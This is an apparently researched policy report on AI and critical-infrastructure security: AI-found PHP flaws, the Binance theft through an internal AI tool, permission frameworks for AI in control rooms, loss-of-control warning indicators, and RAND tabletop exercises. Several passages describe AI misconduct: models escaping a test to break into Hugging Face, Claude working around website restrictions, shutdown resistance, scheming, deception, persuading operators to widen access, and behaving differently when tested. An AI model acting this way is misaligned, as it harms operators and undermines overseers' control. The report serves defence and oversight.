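The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind roughly 70% of websites. In August 2026, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Weeks later, the Google-owned security company Wiz independently found the same problems using both OpenAI and Google models. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes two flaws in how PHP handles memory. Either could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and the PHP project rated the severity of both at 9.2 out of 10.

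Differential access could not have kept this ability from attackers. Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model.

PHP's developers planned to publish the flaws and the patches together at 2 p.m. GMT on October 21. A day earlier, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' secret identifying numbers and said the flaws let attackers take over servers. The post got some details wrong, including the release date and the severity score, and has since been deleted. But attackers could still learn from it that a very serious flaw existed and which versions of PHP to study. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the developers kept to their schedule but said they would release the patches earlier if the details became public or attacks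 began.

Website owners had no patch to install that night. Britain's NCSC and the European Union's cybersecurity team, CERT-EU, told them to be ready to patch as soon as fixes were released. CERT-EU added that anyone who couldn't patch immediately should consider taking exposed applications off public networks. Websites across the internet went offline before the patches were ready, according to Constantin.

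PHP released patches for two critical flaws on October 21. Operators spent that day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). By then, examples of working attack code had begun to appear. Several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Those running some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them (Fadilpašić, 2026, *PHP releases emergency fixes*).

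Arghire described the early activity as probing, while Fadilpašić reported that hackers were actively exploiting the flaws. On October 26, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another flaw that could let attackers run code, this time with no emergency patch.

OpenAI presented the case as proof that AI can find flaws of this size before criminals do. Defenders had a head start of at least seven weeks, but it ended before the patches were released. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release and three days before the forum post. Either word had leaked earlier or someone else had found the flaws, as Wiz had. Even a website that patched within an hour of the release had been vulnerable for four days after the first known attempt.

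Websites are also easier to repair than most systems. Their owners can usually install an update the same day, and few people are harmed if a site is offline for an evening. But a water plant has to keep running while its operators wait for a patch.

### Protecting equipment that will not be patched in time

Some protections do not depend on any particular patch. For this reason, Anthropic's May report recommends the basic controls published by NIST and the NCSC, including safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which CSIS wants operators to build on, covers planning and recovery as well as prevention. Four measures matter most for operators of physical equipment.

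**Segmentation** divides a network into parts so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the others. A utility might allow only one maintenance computer to communicate with its pump controllers, and block that computer from email and the web. The American guidance issued after the summer's water attacks begins with the simpler step of disconnecting operational technology from the internet where feasible. If the utility in the example needs a week to do this, it closes the remote route to its controllers 143 days before attackers catch up, whereas patching the same controllers would finish 150 days too late.

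Owners can act quickly once they see the danger. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the number of Danfoss industrial controllers exposed to the internet in France had fallen by 71% after a cyberattack. But many connections are useful. One operator may look after a dozen sites from a laptop, and the company that services the pumps may need to reach them remotely. A utility that removes these links has to pay for more site visits.

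Replacing unsupported equipment is slower and more expensive than patching it. Once a manufacturer stops issuing patches for a controller, finding its flaws faster will not get them fixed. CSIS expects the upgrades to need custom engineering as well as money. Until the controller is replaced, segmentation is its main protection.

**Manual fallback** keeps the service running when the computers fail, as it did for some of the utilities attacked in July, but it takes more staff than normal operation. Suppose a utility has 12 pumping stations and someone must spend an hour at each one, including travel, every eight hours. That adds 36 hours of work a day, or four to five extra people on eight-hour shifts. They must also practice before an emergency so that they know which valves to turn.

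Tested backups shorten the time staff must run a service by hand. A useful backup includes the controllers' programs and settings as well as office files, and staff keep a copy offline, where an intruder can't alter it. Restoring it onto spare equipment once or twice a year shows whether anything is missing.

### Who would pay?

CSIS says that power plants, water utilities and small businesses lag because they lack money, technical expertise and a sense of urgency. Even an owner with all three may spend too little, because a failure mostly harms other people.

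Suppose a water utility can buy a $500,000 upgrade that lasts ten years and cuts the yearly chance of a serious outage from 5% to 1%. If an outage would cost the utility $1 million in repairs and lost income, the upgrade saves it an average of $400,000 over ten years, less than the purchase price. But if the same outage would cost the town's residents and businesses another $10 million, the upgrade saves them an average of $4 million. The town should want the upgrade even though the utility would lose money on it. Competition doesn't push the utility to buy it, because residents can't switch to a safer water company.

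A government can require upgrades, pay for them, or both. The United States does little of either for water systems. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky report that about 80% of American water systems lack even basic cybersecurity. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to strengthen its requirements by reinterpreting existing rules, but backed down after the water sector objected and sued. The agency can still require many systems to assess their risks and keep emergency plans, but many of the smallest are outside its authority.

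A bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff would set tiered security standards and provide $600 million a year. Divided evenly among the country's roughly 50,000 water systems, that is about $12,000 each, which would not replace much equipment. Giving it all to the roughly 5,000 large and medium-sized systems, which serve most of the population, would provide about $120,000 each but leave nothing for the other 45,000, which each serve 3,300 people or fewer. For these small systems, the money may be better spent on shared help, since one engineer can disconnect exposed controllers in many towns. A federal pilot program in Texas already finds and addresses weaknesses at no cost to utilities.

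CSIS wants Congress to require or strongly encourage operators to find and repair flaws, and to fund the work where money is short. It also wants large technology companies to contribute tools and expertise, which would be partly in their own interest because they also depend on open-source software. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its security program for defenders with few resources. This lowers their cost of finding flaws, but it doesn't cover the cost of buying and installing new controllers.

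The June 2026 executive order put the Treasury Department in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to find and repair flaws. Companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, so the clearinghouse can tell a utility which patch is most urgent but can't make the utility install it.

CSIS's most immediately practical proposal is to use the government's buying power. Federal agencies would agree on minimum security requirements for business software, with advice from the Glasswing companies, and six months later would apply them to everything the government and its contractors buy. This needs no new law. Other customers would probably benefit too, because software makers prefer to sell one version to everyone. But the requirements would do almost nothing for old equipment, such as a pump controller installed fifteen years ago.

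## What should AI be allowed to do inside sensitive systems?

An operator that gives an AI model authority over its equipment can still be exposed after patching its software and taking its controllers off the internet. The model has a login, so a firewall that may stop an outsider's model doesn't keep it out. If the model malfunctions, or an attacker takes it over, it can do whatever its access allows. A workshop report from CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, separates this danger from attacks that outsiders carry out with AI.

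Operators can limit the damage an AI could do inside a sensitive system by deciding in advance what it can reach and what it may do there. The limits should be tightest where a mistake would cause severe harm that would spread before anyone could stop it. These limits make the AI less useful, so operators will be tempted to loosen them.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of the exchange's own AI tools in the attack. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, which carries Reuters' account of the company's first findings. Binance noticed and replaced the engineer's computer and credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

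In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers.

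Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five internet-connected wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the next day, said the company had found no sign that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The thieves apparently didn't need the keys, because they could submit withdrawals to a service that was allowed to use them.

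Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the theft. North Korea denies it.

Accounts of AI's part in the theft differ. Constantin first says that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but the article's timeline shows them using it only to reach the two developers' computers and relying on stolen credentials after that. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", the practice of having AI write programs from plain-language requests. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

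Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagrees with Zhao about what was new in the hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argues that only the victim's AI was new. He says the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, were old techniques that didn't require a model.

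The timeline supports Segal, though it doesn't rule out that the attackers also used AI of their own. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, Binance's findings are preliminary and await an independent review, and the company is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much the AI tool helped, or whether the attackers tricked it or simply gave it orders from an engineer's account. If the tool hadn't been able to reach the developers' computers, the attackers would have needed another route, and after four months of preparation they might have found one.

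Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

### Context, affordances and permissions

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to set limits on what AI may do inside sensitive systems. It comes from Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. The proposal is designed to prevent loss of control, but most of it would also restrict a thief who had hijacked an AI.

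Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape human control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. An operator can't set a safe limit on abilities nobody can measure, but it does know what it has connected the AI to. The framework therefore deals with three things outside the model.

An AI's *deployment context* is where it works and what it does there. A model that transcribes old documents for an army works in the same environment as one that helps the army choose targets, but only the second is in a high-stakes context.

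*Affordances* are the tools and connections that let an AI affect the world, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. *Permissions* are what the operator authorizes the AI to do with them. An AI might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts. Permission to publish would be useless without a connection to the site.

Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and is likely to spread because of complexity and lack of time. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They chose the first two partly by reviewing 130 works on loss of control and picking out 12 concrete scenarios. The scenarios are hypothetical, so the list depends on which disasters writers have imagined.

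### An assistant in a power-grid control room

Suppose a company that runs high-voltage lines wants an AI assistant to plan when crews can switch off a line for repair. Operators in the company's control room monitor the power flowing through each line and open or close circuit breakers remotely.

The company first has to decide whether the context is high-stakes. This one is, because a bad plan could black out a city within minutes. Using an assistant in the same room only to search equipment manuals would not count as high-stakes.

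Next, the company looks for ways one failure could cause others. Suppose three lines share a load of 900 megawatts equally, and each can carry 400. If the assistant schedules a repair on one of them at the busiest hour, the other two must carry 450 each. Protective equipment disconnects overloaded lines to prevent damage, so the city could lose all 900 megawatts. The company should also ask which model neighboring companies use, because two companies with the same assistant might make the same mistake on the same day.

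It then goes through the possible affordances, asks whether the task needs each one, and gives the smallest permission that will do.

| Tool or connection | Needed for the task? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Line and voltage readings | Yes | Read only |
| Repair schedule | Yes | Propose changes for an operator to confirm |
| Network simulator | Yes | Run tests on a copy of the grid's data |
| Messages to repair crews | No, operators can send them | None |
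| Breaker controls | No | None, and no connection |
| Internet | No | None, and no connection |

Stix and colleagues advise considering everything an affordance makes possible, including in combination with others. For example, readings that show which lines are close to their limits are harmless while they stay in the control room, but an assistant with internet access could pass them to an attacker.

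The company should enforce these limits through the assistant's account permissions and the network's wiring, not just through the instructions it gives the assistant. Claude has worked around restrictions on real websites, and it is harder to get around a missing network connection than a missing permission.

If the assistant produces 100 plans a week and an operator spends five minutes reviewing each, the reviews take more than eight hours. To save time, the company might let minor changes through unreviewed, such as moving a repair by an hour on a line with plenty of spare capacity. Stix and colleagues ask operators to weigh savings like this against the loss of oversight each time they widen a permission, and to repeat the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

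They also warn that an advanced AI might persuade people to give it more access. During a storm, the assistant might tell an exhausted operator that it could restore power sooner if it controlled the breakers, and it might be right. The company should decide beforehand who can grant such a request, require more than one person to approve it, and set a time limit on the extra access.

None of this prevents bad advice. An operator who has approved 500 sound plans may barely read the next one. An ordinary simulator that the assistant can't alter would catch the 450-megawatt overload even if the plan came with a persuasive explanation, but it wouldn't catch a plan based on false readings.

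### Deriving limits from wrong answers

A real control room has far more tools and permissions than the table above lists, and somebody has to decide which to restrict first. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes using the model's mistakes to decide. The agency first tests the model on questions like those it will face at work. For each question the model reliably gets wrong, the agency lists what the model would need to act on its wrong answer. It then removes the items on that list that acting on the right answer doesn't require.

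Their worked example is an AI assistant at an intelligence agency. Someone has uploaded 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some of the lines are marked to show how secret they are. An analyst cleared only for secret material, one level below top secret, asks for a summary.

The assistant should suggest a marking for each unmarked line, send the suggestions to a human reviewer, and leave those lines out of the summary for now. If it marked them all top secret, it would hide material that the analyst may be entitled to see. If it marked them all unclassified, or left them unmarked, and included them in the summary, it might reveal top-secret information.

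Together, the wrong answers require ten permissions. Pistillo and colleagues remove two of them, the permissions to write markings into the notes and to summarize unmarked lines. The assistant can then carry out the right answer but none of the wrong ones.

The method is attractive because an agency can start using it now, with evidence it produces itself. But the example is hypothetical, and Pistillo and colleagues do not report trying the method on a real model. They acknowledge that tests can be biased or unrealistic, miss important cases, or fail if a model recognizes them and behaves differently. The method also depends on the agency's ability to enforce the limits.

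Removing permissions also doesn't help when right and wrong answers need the same ones. The grid assistant uses the same permission to propose a safe repair time as to propose a disastrous one, so removing it would block both. The method is also harder to use on stronger models. A model that answers every test question correctly gives the agency no mistakes to work from, even if it would make a serious one in a situation the test left out. Pistillo and colleagues offer the method as a supplement to other safety work, and it can't replace that work.

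### Dependence on a few suppliers

Many operators are adopting AI before deciding what it should be allowed to do. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is becoming essential to running the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They think operators are adopting it faster than they are learning to manage the risks. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) similarly describes how AI that acts without human oversight or supplies the main basis for federal decisions is spreading rapidly through government, defense and infrastructure.

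Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The comparison is good because a connection added for convenience is hard to remove once people's work depends on it. The controllers that attackers reached in July 2026 were exposed this way. The paper is less convincing when it contrasts a utility, where an AI failure could cut off power or water, with a bank, where a customer might get a needless fraud alert. Binance's losses suggest that AI inside a financial company can be involved in something much worse.

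The Carnegie paper also points to the concentration of AI investment in a handful of companies. Suppose ten power companies each depend on an AI supplier with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they use ten separate suppliers whose failures are unrelated, it is practically impossible for all ten to be hit in the same year. If they share one supplier, the chance is 1%. In both cases, the number of companies hit averages one every ten years. But a company that fails alone can borrow crews and power from its neighbors, which it can't do if they have failed too.

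AI also depends on the critical systems that rely on it, because its data centers need power, water and communications. A long blackout could therefore shut down the AI that operators need to restore power. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave utilities with fewer people who can run a plant by hand if the AI fails.

They recommend that companies and federal and state governments apply the established practices for introducing risky technology into critical systems now, because later changes will cost more and the current rush of investment can help cover the cost. The advice on timing is sound, but the companies that would have to pay are competing to move quickly.

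Stix and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to gradually weaken their own framework. As models improve, operators gain more by giving them wider access, and those who hold back fall behind. The result would be what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a disaster, and only a trigger is missing, which could be an AI with the wrong goals or a plain malfunction. They argue that a disaster would probably come eventually, because nobody can rule out malfunctions and every change to the model, its tools or its surroundings is another chance for something to go wrong.

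Stix and colleagues' argument depends on how the risk varies over time. If each change carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one in 100 changes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if safeguards improve so quickly that the risk halves with each change, the overall chance stays below 2%, however many changes follow. The researchers do not estimate these probabilities. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, advises delaying the state of vulnerability where possible and, in some cases, giving up a deployment.

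### Do tight limits make defenders too slow?

Attackers who use AI can act within seconds, so a defender who must wait for a person's approval may lose before anyone answers. Binance responded to the theft by investing more in AI that detects attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post. Stix and colleagues accept that the limits they propose make AI less useful, and an operator might reasonably decide that a slow defense is more dangerous than an AI with fewer limits.

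The theft only partly supports this argument. No committee could have met during the first four minutes, but the thieves were still withdrawing money nearly four hours after they began. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all of them. Binance had no switch that would have stopped everything, so a faster defender could not have used one either. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on Britain's Zero Energy network took hours, so people could have responded if something had alerted them.

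Detecting an attack mostly requires permission to read, which is the easiest kind to grant. It is harder to decide whether an AI may act on what it finds. One sensible rule is to let it take quick actions that people can easily undo. Suppose an exchange handles 100,000 withdrawals a day, and its AI may hold any of them for ten minutes while a person checks. If it wrongly holds one in 1,000, then 100 customers a day wait ten minutes, which is a small inconvenience for a chance to stop a theft of billions.

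Wrongly opening a circuit breaker can do harm that is impossible to undo, because the people who lose power may include a patient on a ventilator at home. An attacker could also feed a defensive AI false alarms until it shut down the service it was protecting. Simpler machines can often act quickly enough where speed is essential. The equipment that disconnects overloaded lines already acts in a fraction of a second. It follows fixed rules that engineers can test, and it can't be persuaded to ignore them.

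Speed best justifies letting an AI act when it is defending computer networks, where it can isolate a suspect laptop at once and a technician can reconnect it an hour later. Speed is a much weaker justification for decisions that nobody can reverse.

### Military and nuclear command

A military commander faces the same pressure for speed, from an enemy who may also be using AI, and mistakes do more harm. One of Stix and colleagues' examples of losing control is an AI that escalates a conflict until both sides are bombing each other. They would judge most military uses case by case, but they would reject giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

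The case for this exception is that the framework's other protections all depend on someone being able to recover from an error, for example by revoking a permission, and no one can recall a launched missile. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike also gains little from a machine that could respond within minutes, because it doesn't need to respond that quickly.

An AI that can't launch weapons could still do great harm, because leaders act on warnings and a false one can lead them to launch. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An AI that combined such signals into one confident assessment might have given Petrov no reason to doubt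 it. If commanders use AI for warning, they should also see the original readings and data from a second kind of sensor, such as radar, that hasn't passed through the same model.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warnings and advice that a leader receives. In 2024 China and the United States affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

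Promises about other weapons are looser. A 2023 US directive requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every strike. More than 50 countries have endorsed a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Its first version, in February 2023, included the pledge on nuclear weapons, but the version countries endorsed that November did not.

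The nuclear pledges and the declaration are political commitments, not treaties, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. These documents also say little about what human control requires in practice. A president who had ten minutes to decide and saw only an AI's summary of the evidence would satisfy the wording of the 2024 statement. The 2022 pledge also calls for human involvement in preparing that summary, but doesn't say how much of the evidence a person must check.

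## What could governments do once an AI attack is under way?

A government under attack by an AI could disconnect the systems most at risk, shut down the data centers the AI was using, and run essential services by hand or from backups until it was safe to reconnect. The government has no reliable way to destroy an AI that has already copied itself around the world. The first few days therefore matter most, but officials may not yet know who or what is attacking.

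A response has five stages: warning, attribution, isolation, counteraction and recovery. Isolation means cutting the AI off from networks and machines, and counteraction means attacking the AI itself. Most published plans cover only some of these stages and address loss of control more than misuse.

### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies prepare for a threat by listing what they would expect to see before it arrives, then checking whether any of it is happening. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organization, applies this method to AI. An *indicator* is a type of behavior that would suggest people are losing control of an AI, such as resisting shutdown. An *indication* is documented evidence that the behavior has occurred, such as a log of a model disabling its own shutdown script.

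Their seven indicators are scheming (secretly pursuing other goals while seeming to obey), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, drift (a gradual loss of good behavior), and goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but does harm in a new situation). By February 2026 researchers had documented all seven. The warning level depends on where the indicators appear and how often.

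| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

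The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed another company, which is a sign of level 4. The scale also suits a gradual loss of control, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think is most likely, better than a sudden one. One very capable model could take the world from level 1 to level 5 before anyone recorded a second incident.

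A warning is of little use if nobody has decided how to respond to it. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from RAND's European branch, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also differed on when to escalate.

The study also notes that models may behave differently in tests and that nobody may be monitoring an open-weight model. Most of the seven indicators are easiest for a model's developer to see. When someone else is running the model, the first warning has to come from the target. Even though the July attack involved a closed model, Hugging Face noticed it, not OpenAI.

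### Three frameworks that don't match

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts after the last warning level, when an AI is already out of control. The three frameworks define loss of control differently and cover different stages.

| | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Somani and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control means | The operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the AI does | Oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with possibly catastrophic results | An AI is outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
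| Stages covered | Warning | Detection, escalation, containment and mitigation | Containment, neutralization and recovery |
| Scale | Levels 0–5, by evidence | No agreed thresholds | Classes 0–2, by the response needed |

The Hugging Face break-in arguably meets the RAND Europe definition, but it does not meet Gruetzemacher's, because OpenAI could have shut its models down with little disruption. The numbering could also confuse people in a crisis, since Level 2 on the first scale means a few isolated incidents, whereas a Class 2 response in Gruetzemacher's scheme means shutting down power grids. Gruetzemacher uses "containment" for cutting an AI off from the infrastructure it runs on, which this report calls the isolation stage.

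All three frameworks assume that responders already know they are dealing with loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an emergency more broadly, to include people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. A government needs a plan at least that broad for the first days of an attack, when it can't tell whether the attacker is a rogue AI or a hostile state.

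### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Attribution was the central problem in four exercises that RAND ran over two months starting in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and required no preparation. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack.

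The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have established that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Different people played each time, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
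|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **14** | **13** | **12** | **11** | **50** |

The players had three main suspects. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

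A president can't mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on network security. Suppose advisers put the odds at 50% for China, 30% for a rogue AI and 20% for terrorists. Mobilizing against China, the most likely suspect, would still be wrong half the time, and if the attacker was a rogue AI, it would alienate the country whose help mattered most. The players also said that fear of further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses, so they would feel the most pressure to act before they knew who was responsible.

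The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever is responsible for the attack. They chose to harden critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Hardening contains an AI by protecting its targets, and the players could have asked for it years before the attack. Isolating a data center has a downside even when it is the right choice, because a data center that an AI has entered may also hold a hospital's records.

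### What the players found missing

In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they didn't know which machines were at risk or whether the government could switch them off. They resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which is far too broad for deciding what to disconnect first. A targeted shutdown would need the help of the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them foreign. Some players wanted physical off switches, because an attacker that controls a machine's software could disable a software switch. Others worried about the security and civil-rights risks of putting such switches in so many products.

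They also wanted people who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI, work out where it came from, and judge whether its release was deliberate. Most people with those skills work for AI companies. Other requests included:

- ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis
- a means of attacking the rogue AI
- rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
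- a crisis channel to China
- communications that the AI could not have compromised, which came up in only one run

Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players wanted citizens to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse.

### What a two-hour exercise can show

Tabletop exercises are useful for finding questions that nobody has prepared to answer. In one, former senior officials who were asked to shut down vulnerable infrastructure didn't know what to unplug. But an exercise can't show whether a shutdown would work, because nobody shuts anything down, or how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote it into the scenario.

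The design of the exercise also influences what seems important. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so it isn't surprising that the players wanted better attribution. RAND counted only 17 of the 50 players as current or former officials, and it recruited partly among people already interested in AI.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 players. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

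The players in these sessions spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. Attribution was not among the main issues. As in the American runs, the players did not know which of their own systems were most exposed, and they lacked independent experts on the AI. They had to trust a developer that had reasons to play down the danger. These gaps are more credible because they appeared in two quite different scenarios, although both sets of exercises used the same RAND method.

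RAND plans to repeat the Robot Insurgency with some of the missing tools supplied, such as rapid attribution. That would better test whether the tools lead to different decisions.

### Attribution in a real case

The Hugging Face break-in shows how attribution can work. The attack involved "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face announced it without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Arnold and Llerena emphasize in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that nothing obliged OpenAI to report the incident.

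Attributing an AI attack means establishing which model carried it out, who was running the model, and whether they intended the attack. Technical evidence at the target may help with the first two, but the third often depends on records that only the operator has. If the models had instead escaped from a Chinese company's test, American officials might have spent those five days looking at an unexplained attack from China.

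Hugging Face also had trouble getting help with its investigation. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) reports that the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to analyze the attack, and attributes this to restrictions that AI companies adopt for fear of a government ban. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Sherman (2026). Governments and AI companies could avoid this problem by approving emergency access for investigators in advance.

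Experts disagree about whether to call the incident a case of rogue AI. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that no human directed the intrusion. Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) argues that talk of rogue AI is self-serving hype that steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. The two views are compatible on the facts. Nobody ordered the attack, but OpenAI had built the models and was running the test, so investigators still had someone to hold responsible.

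Mandatory reporting would make attribution less dependent on developers' goodwill. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress. Seven days is reasonable for learning from accidents but too long for an emergency, since the AI agents in RAND's scenario had spread worldwide within a week.

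### A center for sharing threat information

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where the US government and AI companies would combine what they know. For example, intelligence agencies may know that a terrorist group is looking for a particular pathogen, and an AI company may notice a customer asking suspicious questions about it, but neither may see the danger without the other's information.

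Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The government would share intelligence and run classified tests of frontier models. To encourage companies to take part, rules would prevent officials from using the shared information to punish them, and companies acting in good faith would have some protection from liability. The center would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law. Hersman models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines secret information from different agencies under rules that protect Americans' privacy.

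Hersman would begin by sharing information about biological threats, because the channels for cyber threats are already better developed. But export-control law can make it a crime to pass on information that might help someone build a weapon, so a company that discovers its model can provide such help may find it safer to keep quiet. Competition law may also discourage rival companies from pooling information. Security clearances are slow to obtain and limited to US citizens, so many company experts could see only less secret versions of the intelligence. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* also supports sharing in both directions, but notes that sharing some intelligence would expose its sources.

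*After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes instead that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence collect information on AI risks, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This might be faster than creating a new center, but companies may be reluctant to share information with an intelligence office without the protections Hersman describes.

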